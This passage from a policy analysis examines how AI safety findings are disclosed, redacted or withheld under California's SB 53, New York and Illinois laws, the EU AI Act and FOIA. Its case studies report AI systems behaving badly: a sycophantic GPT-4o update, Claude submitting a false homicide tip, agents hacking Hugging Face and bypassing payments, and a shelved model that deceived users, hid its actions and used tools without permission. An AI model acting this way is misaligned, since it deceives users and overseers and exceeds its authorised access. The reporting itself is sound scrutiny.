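Delaying disclosure solves nearly all of this problem, provided that the delay ends. A company that controls the timing can keep saying a repair is unfinished, so the contract should probably set a date for disclosure. An organization can also use security as a pretext for hiding something embarrassing, as Richard Perkins suspected when the NRC redacted the analysis of dam failures. An evaluator can limit that abuse if allowed to read the redacted passage and say whether the redaction was justified.

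The risk that rivals will copy a developer's work is the argument for secrecy that redaction handles worst. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

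Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than protecting its profits. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing methods that speed it up would increase the danger. But outsiders need the evidence about speed to judge that danger. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a qualified reader might well have reached a different conclusion from it.

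A related dispute shows that a public summary can omit uncertainty in the private assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

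The public sentence agreed with the central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Outsiders know this only because METR read the private version and had permission to discuss it.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for METR's assessment without the redactions. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, called the redacted information highly commercially sensitive and conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason for not publishing information did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

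Byrne's proposal answers the argument about rivals fairly well, if the committee can keep the evidence confidential. Legislators would see it, but the public would still have to trust someone else's reading of it. Publishing the evidence after a delay might help the public more, since research methods lose their commercial value as rivals catch up. But evidence about how dangerous a model was also becomes much less useful once the company has replaced the model.

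Whether a summary is good enough depends partly on how settled the science is. An accountant can certify a company's books in a few sentences because the profession has agreed rules and readers know what the certificate means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has no comparable way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Brundage and colleagues put more weight on expert auditors, because many details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Cotra's argument is stronger for loss of control, at least for now, but a good summary loses much less when the evidence is a simple count such as 9 in 40.

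A developer may test less because it fears that a lawyer will one day show a jury the evaluator's report as proof that the company knew about the danger. On this view, the safest course is not to run the test or not to write down the result. Publishing only a redacted version or a summary doesn't solve this, because an injured person who sues can ask for the full report whatever the company has published. Publication does make such lawsuits more likely, since it tells people that the report exists.

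Companies in other industries have made the same argument and asked courts to recognise a privilege for "self-critical analysis". In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a shipping company's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the company to hand them over. The court doubted that disclosure would stop routine safety reviews, because companies have other reasons to do them, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

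That reasoning applies to AI developers too, though perhaps less strongly. A shipping company knows that seamen get hurt, but a developer may think a catastrophe is so unlikely that a damaging document is the larger risk. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, which wouldn't let the company escape liability for harm. Requiring the test would be a more direct answer. BLM's specialists wrote their predictions about grazing because the law required a study, and a developer under a similar duty couldn't avoid a bad result by not testing.

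### Can a state force a developer to publish?

The Constitution limits even a legislature that rejects these arguments. The government may have to pay the owner if it destroys a trade secret by publishing it, subject to the limits in *Monsanto*, and the First Amendment restricts laws that make companies speak.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised both objections to AB 2013, a California law about training data. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary has to cover the sources or owners of the data, for example, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, compels speech and is too vague to follow.

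In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets and details about them could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had explained only in general terms why datasets matter, and hadn't shown that its own were unusual or that it processed them in a special way. He also saw no sign that California was trying to control the output of xAI's models.

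The ruling is encouraging for laws about safety tests, though it was preliminary and a company with a more specific claim might do better. A developer trying to stop publication of a test result would have to explain which detail would help a rival, and that would be difficult for the bare figure of 9 in 40. But AB 2013 requires only a summary, and a law that required the evaluator's complete method would face a much stronger trade secret claim.

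The speech objection depends on whether the law demands facts or opinions. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has some freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social-media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because the requirement forced them to take positions on contested subjects.

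A count of successful attacks looks like a fact, although a company might argue that the choice of test makes it controversial. A law that required the vice-president to publish an opinion on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge. The evaluator's advice to delay falls between these two cases. It is an opinion, but the company could publish it as a record of what one employee recommended without endorsing it.

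## What do AI laws make public, and what do they keep confidential?

AI laws make developers publish their safety plans and summaries of their test results. Most of the detail stays inside the company or goes to a government office that keeps it confidential. California's law does not require a developer to tell the public that one of its specialists opposed a release, and the laws modelled on it don't appear to either.

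### What California's law gives the public

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose the imaginary AI company is one of them.

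The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
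- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The evaluator's pathogen test fits this definition well, but a test showing that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves probably would not, because that harm comes to one user at a time.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and reviews risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The company must also follow the framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Readers of the imaginary company's framework might learn that a vice-president makes the final decision on releases, but they would not learn what the vice-president did with a particular warning.

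The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as the report.

It is unclear whether the company would have to publish the 9 successes in 40. The law covers assessments the company conducted under its framework, so a test the evaluator ran on their own initiative might fall outside it. Even if the test is covered, the law doesn't define "summary" or require numbers. A company might well comply by writing that some attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded but that it judged the overall risk acceptable. It could leave out the advice to delay, because that is not a test result.

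A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk somewhat limits what the company can say. If the company wrote that its safeguards had withstood every attack, the Attorney General could sue. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a vice-president who honestly thought the test unrealistic would have a fair defence for a vaguer sentence.

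Unlike the classic environmental impact statement, the report needs no public draft, and the developer can publish it at the moment of release.

### What only the state receives

A company may use a model internally for months, to write code or do research, before selling it, or may never sell it at all. A large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from this internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The office must let only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries.

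Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Employees who assess or manage these risks can also report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General.

All three kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. The exemption is broader than the federal ones because it covers the whole report, requires no showing that release would do harm, and never expires. A journalist who requested an internal-use summary could not get part of it released by arguing that the part was harmless.

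The state constitution required the Legislature to justify this secrecy. The Legislature found that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident, but it didn't mention trade secrets. Those concerns are a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired weakness, but they do little to justify withholding, years later, the fact that a company had found a serious risk.

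The public will see summaries of some reports. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual "anonymized and aggregated" report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for the employee reports. Both must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. The law does not require such a report on internal-use assessments.

Officials may also pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. This provision does not list the internal-use summaries either. A report sent to a federal agency might become a federal record that anyone could request under FOIA, although Exemption 4 would probably protect much of it.

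The emergency office doesn't approve or reject models, so it makes no decision that a court could review and has no reason to compile an administrative record. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

### Redactions need a reason, but omissions don't

A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description somewhat resembles a Vaughn index, but a judge reads it only if the Attorney General sues.

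When New York was considering its own law, the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed having to justify redactions and argued that it would be more effective not to require the disclosure of trade secrets and other confidential information at all. The association has a point, since explaining a redaction can reveal part of the secret, as METR found with Anthropic's redactions. But without a justification, readers can't tell whether a company is protecting a research method or hiding a bad result. California lets a developer say less when a full explanation would reveal too much.

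The rule's bigger weakness is that the law requires only summaries. If the company blacks out "9 in 40" in its transparency report, it has to give a reason and keep the figure for five years, but it has to do neither if it writes a summary without the figure. SB 53 has no general requirement to keep the evaluator's full report, and it doesn't name anyone who may inspect the unredacted text. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

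Martinez (2025), writing in a business law review, cites a lawyer's view that California's disclosure duties bring open governance into conflict with trade-secret law. The statute mostly avoids that conflict because the developer first decides what is secret and the public has no way to appeal. A company could claim a failed safeguard as a trade secret, even though the claim is weak, and probably nobody outside the company could test it.

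### What lawmakers removed in September 2025

An earlier version of the bill would have made more information public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns". The most important change for disclosure was to require the confidential summaries, instead of public risk assessments, for models that a company uses only internally.

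They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Within the industry, Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments.

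The audits that were dropped would have given the Attorney General something to act on, but the public would have learned almost nothing from them. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the audits would have started only in 2030. An auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, then sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" that was exempt from the Public Records Act.

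Another change in wording may matter more. Earlier drafts required a company to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", but the final law requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" a list of subjects. This wording allows more general descriptions.

The change to internal-use assessments was a serious loss. AI developers now use their own models for much of their research, and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic examined this use. The public can read METR's conclusions because Anthropic agreed to their publication, which SB 53 would not have required. Lawmakers could have addressed the concern about rivals by requiring publication only once the model was on sale or out of date.

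### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, discusses how to put SB 53 into practice. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They consider the law a critical first step that should produce evidence for later policy. They note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information.

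The writers know the law well but have close ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state study behind SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the emergency office that receives the reports. Even so, they conclude that California must become better able to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Both recommendations concern the "verify" half of the bargain, which the statute covers least. An official can't tell from a two-page summary whether it fairly describes the evaluator's work.

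SB 53's definition of an incident has already proved too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The reason seems to be that, apart from cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, the law covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company's computers can easily meet none of these conditions. The 9 successes in 40 would also fall outside the law, because they happened in a test and hurt nobody.

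California has begun to add outside checks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to new laws that provide them: SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

On 18 November the state proposed going further. The proposals include independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Compulsory testing would address the worry that a company avoids bad results by not looking for them. It would help outsiders much less if the test reports were kept confidential, as the incident reports are.

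### New York and Illinois start in January 2027

Other states have copied California's basic design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and the laws in New York and Illinois. Both laws will take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as California's. It exempts accredited universities that do academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely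 with California*.

New York will also have a dedicated regulator. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and enforce parts of it. Financial regulators are used to reading companies' confidential documents, so the office may become better than an emergency agency at noticing when a summary lacks detail, though this would help the public only indirectly.

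The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires more checking. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state emergency agency regular summaries of their internal-use assessments, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act also creates confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns.

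From January 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the United States and describes the audits as "compliance audits". An auditor who checks whether the company followed its own rules might find that the vice-president had full authority to release the model and had read the evaluator's report first, in which case the company would pass. The auditor would have no obvious reason to decide whether the vice-president or the evaluator was right about the pathogen test, although a good auditor would at least see that they disagreed.

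The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a strong argument against writing a particular pathogen test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a company to disclose the result of whatever test it ran, since that duty wouldn't go out of date when the tests changed.

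### The European Union collects more and publishes little

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the two together the most authoritative reading of the law short of a court ruling. The Commission has also indicated that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

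A company that follows the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a full report on each model. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to go ahead. Of the documents discussed here, this report is the most likely to contain the reasons for overruling a specialist. The vice-president would have to defend the release in writing to a regulator that can ask further questions. The code doesn't expressly require the company to mention that its own evaluator disagreed, but leaving this out would make its account of the decision rather misleading.

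The public gets much less. Companies that sign the code promise to publish a summary of the report, but only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code.

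People can still ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general rules on access, which allow disclosure when there is an overriding public interest. A requester would have to prove that interest, because the presumption that helped the campaigners in the glyphosate cases covers information about emissions, not test results for an AI model.

The table puts the main documents together. The New York and Illinois entries on redaction are inferences from how closely both acts follow California's.

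| Document | Who receives it | Public? | Grounds for redaction | Must it show internal disagreement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: safety framework | Everyone | Yes | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | No |
| California: summary of risk assessments for a released model | Everyone | Yes | The same | No |
| California: summary of internal-use assessments | Emergency office | No | None needed, since nobody publishes it | No |
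| California: incident report | Emergency office | No, apart from yearly aggregated figures | The yearly report must omit trade secrets and security details | No |
| California: employee report | Attorney General | No, apart from yearly aggregated figures | The same | Only if the employee describes it |
| New York: safety framework (from 2027) | Everyone | Yes | Probably as in California | Apparently not |
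| Illinois: safety framework (from 2027) | Everyone | Yes | Probably as in California | Apparently not |
| Illinois: summary of internal-use assessments (from 2027) | State emergency agency | Probably not | Probably none needed | Apparently not |
| EU code: full model report | AI Office | No | None needed for the public, since Article 78 protects it | Reasons for going ahead, yes; objections, not expressly |
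| EU code: summary of that report | Everyone | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information, details that would weaken safeguards | No |

California also requires large developers to let the employees responsible for these risks report a serious danger anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee on its investigation every month and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter. An evaluator whom a vice-president had overruled could use this procedure to reach the board, unless the company had classified the evaluator's job as one without responsibility for these risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. As with the NRC's process for differing opinions, the employee learns more about the outcome than the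 public does.

### The federal framework and the 60 withheld pages

The White House announced that it had finalised a "voluntary" framework on 1 August 2026 for reviewing certain advanced AI models before release. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the White House described the framework only in general terms and did not disclose its contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part. Allen was writing for Protect Democracy, a campaign group that is suing to obtain this information.

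Protect Democracy made its FOIA request on 7 August and sued on 1 September, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, asking for a preliminary injunction. The defendants are that White House office, the White House science office, and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. The group sued a few days before the ordinary limit of 20 working days ran out, so it had presumably asked for expedited processing.

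On 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the records at issue, 60 pages in total, under three exemptions:

- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold.
- Exemption 5 covers internal advice and drafts.

Exemption 5 looks like the weakest of the three grounds for withholding the framework itself. The White House has announced that it finished the framework, and officials now apply its rules to companies, so it looks like a settled position under *Sierra Club* rather than a draft. FOIA also requires agencies to publish policy statements they have adopted. The government could probably still withhold earlier drafts and emails about the framework.

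Exemptions 1 and 3 don't depend on whether a document is final. Parts of the framework may well deserve classification, for example if they describe how officials test a model's ability to attack military networks. Classifying every page seems harder to justify, including any that name the participating companies or cite the government's legal authority. Even so, courts usually defer to the government on national security, so they may let it withhold the whole framework.

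The lawsuit concerns the rules of the review, so it wouldn't release an AI company's test results even if Protect Democracy won completely. Exemption 4 would still protect a developer's own reports. But without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether federal reviewers have to write down their findings, whether they can recommend a delay, or who may overrule them.

### What the federal testing centre publishes

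The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. It has published some of its work, including a critical 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Press reports in June 2026 suggested that it had stopped publishing results. Those reports call for some caution, because outsiders can't tell a change in policy from a temporary gap in publication.

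The published evaluation of DeepSeek is a poor guide to what the public would learn about an American company's model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre could test them without promising the developer anything, but an American developer can ask for confidentiality before it gives the centre access to an unreleased model.

Suppose CAISI repeated the evaluator's test and got past the safeguards 12 times in 40. A journalist could argue that Exemption 4 shouldn't apply because the government produced this number rather than obtaining it from the company. FlyersRights made the same argument about the FAA's comments on the Boeing 737 MAX and lost, but a count of successes alone would reveal much less of a company's technical data. CAISI might also claim Exemption 5 if its staff had prepared the result to help officials decide what to tell the company.

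### When a federal decision would leave a reviewable record

The Administrative Procedure Act covers only agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency, so a decision the President made personally would fall outside the act. The agency's action must also be final, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences.

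A voluntary review probably fails the second part of that test. If officials read the evaluator's report, suggest a delay and leave the choice to the company, they have not changed anyone's legal position. Protect Democracy contends that the executive branch is in practice choosing which companies can release their products. If it proved that companies have no real choice, a court might treat the outcome of a review as a decision. The government therefore has a legal as well as a political reason to keep calling the framework voluntary.

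A company's ability to challenge a government order in court depends partly on the legal power behind the order. According to an October article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That decision had immediate legal force, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it could not count on the usual review of whether the decision was arbitrary.

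A licensing law would change this most clearly. If Congress required an agency to approve each frontier model, each approval or refusal would be a final action, and the agency would need a record to defend it. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is a step in this direction and would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before release. In a licensing case, the evaluator's report would belong in the record if the agency had considered it. But the agency could file the report under seal, and in Washington, D.C., and the western states it could leave most of its own staff's advice out of the record. California's proposed shutdown power could produce a similar record in the state courts.

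Someone would also need standing to sue. A company whose model the agency had rejected would easily have it. Members of the public who opposed an approval would have to show a concrete and likely injury to themselves, as people who fish near a planned mine can. A general fear that someone might use the model to make a pathogen would probably not be enough. So even a licensing law might produce court records mostly when the government refused a model, and an approval granted over the objections of the agency's own specialists might never reach a judge.

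## How have disputed safety findings inside AI companies become public?

Most of what outsiders know about disputed safety findings in AI companies comes from the companies themselves, the press or lawsuits. A company's own account can appear within days or weeks, but the company chooses what goes into it. A lawsuit usually takes years but can produce the emails in which staff objected. Employees and securities filings have added fewer documents.

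Several of the best-documented cases concern Meta, which develops AI and owns Facebook and Instagram. Some involve social media rather than AI, but they show what the same legal routes could reveal about an AI developer.

### OpenAI explains a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's review.

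OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra signal in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that using the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited the flattery. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Their results generally looked good, and so did those of a trial of the new version with a small number of users.

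OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. The company had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' impressions.

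OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, began to withdraw it on 28 April and published its account on 2 May. The account disclosed the decision, an outline of the analysis, the fact that staff had disagreed and the reason for overruling them. Few companies have disclosed all four. But OpenAI gave no figures from the analysis and did not disclose how many testers had doubts, what they wrote or who made the decision.

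OpenAI also risked less by explaining its problem publicly than a company with a hidden problem would, because users had already seen the flattery. Ordinary users would not see the imaginary evaluator's 9 successes in 40, so the vice-president would have much less reason to explain them publicly.

In the same account, OpenAI also promised to block a release over deception and other bad behaviour, even if user trials went well, and outsiders could later check whether it kept that promise. Previously, it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, not to stop a release.

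### Claude's false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on "unintended" actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. In the best-known incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description.

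Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Other models had exploited basic coding flaws or bypassed payment requirements. The affected organisations included the White House.

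The dates come from a police statement in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip, which the site flags as spam | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

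The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, since it published within 11 days of finding out. Disclosure rules can't reveal a finding that a company hasn't made yet. OpenAI had a similar problem that summer, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company didn't learn of the hack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

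The published accounts describe a problem discovered late, not a warning that a manager rejected. The public disagreement was between Anthropic, which wrote that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", and the police, who replied that their own safeguards had limited the damage and that this did not make the matter less serious. Outsiders received an analysis of what went wrong and learned some of the consequences, including Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access during internal tests, but they learned nothing about any dispute among its staff.

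Anthropic also didn't fully control the announcement, because it had to tell the people affected. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported the story before the company released its report. Most test results involve no outside victim who could make them public.

A company can also publish the raw evidence. After its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic released a transcript so that others could build on its analysis. In modified versions of the scenario that made it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. Readers can use the transcript to check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's behaviour, which they couldn't do with only a summary.

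### The press and a model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

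According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Jain gave two reasons. The model showed "higher levels of deception", which included hiding what it had or hadn't done during a task, and it went beyond its assignments by using outside tools and services without asking permission.

In this case the company acted on the safety finding. The example is useful because scandals alone would suggest that managers always ignore their specialists. The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block releases over deception, although the hacks of that summer may have influenced it more.

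In an earlier example, in August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

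Both stories reflect well on OpenAI's caution, and the company helped publicize them. It gave the August story to Axios first and made Jain available for interview in September. The basic facts are firm because a named official confirmed them, but the company still decided how much detail to give. Outsiders learned the decision on GPT-6.1, the reasons for it and a very general description of the analysis. They did not learn the scores, whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for releasing the model anyway, or how long the company had known about the problems.

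*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praised OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but objected that the decision was OpenAI's to make. OpenAI plans to build future versions on the same underlying model, and the public has to take its word that it will fix the faults. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which the already released GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers in simulations. Outsiders could therefore read more about the dangers of the released model than about those of the one OpenAI held back.

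Press reports based on anonymous sources are harder to assess. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to launch the model that May. One unnamed person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Readers learned within two months of the launch that some staff disagreed with the process, but they could not judge how many did or whether the rushed tests had missed anything.

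Such reports can still reach people with the power to act on them. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), leading Democrats called for new restrictions on AI in November 2026 after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the frontier companies.

### How a lawsuit gets documents out, and how it keeps them in

Someone who sues an AI company can use discovery to demand relevant emails, test results and research, even if they are embarrassing or secret. Attorney-client privilege can protect some of these documents.

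Discovery doesn't make the papers public, however. They normally pass through several stages:

1. The company hands over documents and marks many of them confidential.
2. A protective order, which the two sides often draft together, forbids the other side to show those documents to outsiders. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) the Supreme Court upheld an order of this kind against a newspaper that was itself a party to the lawsuit.
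3. One side attaches some of the documents to a motion or a brief. The public can normally read court filings, so the company may ask the judge to seal them or black out passages.
4. The judge decides. In the Ninth Circuit a company needs "compelling reasons" to seal papers that bear closely on the merits of the case. For a minor procedural motion it only needs "good cause".
5. If the case goes to trial, lawyers show the most useful documents to a jury in open court.

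A trade secret can be a compelling reason to seal a court record, but embarrassment usually isn't. The evaluator's prompts would therefore probably stay sealed, while the advice to delay the release would have a good chance of becoming public if it was important to the case.

A settlement can stop the process at any stage. Papers that neither side filed in court remain under the protective order, which often requires the side that received them to return or destroy them. The injured family may have good reasons to settle, since they get money and avoid a trial. But the company is then paying partly for silence, and the public has no say in the agreement.

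### Meta's chatbots and its research on young users

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta revealed one of the clearest known cases of AI safety staff losing an argument. The state sued in December 2023, mainly over sexual predators on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that the state had obtained through discovery and filed in court. The messages concerned Meta's plans for AI companions, chatbots with personalities that can hold romantic conversations.

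In early 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it would be neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that played people under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed. According to notes of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted the rules on companions to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and spoke of choice and "non-censorship". Another employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, but that managers had resisted and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

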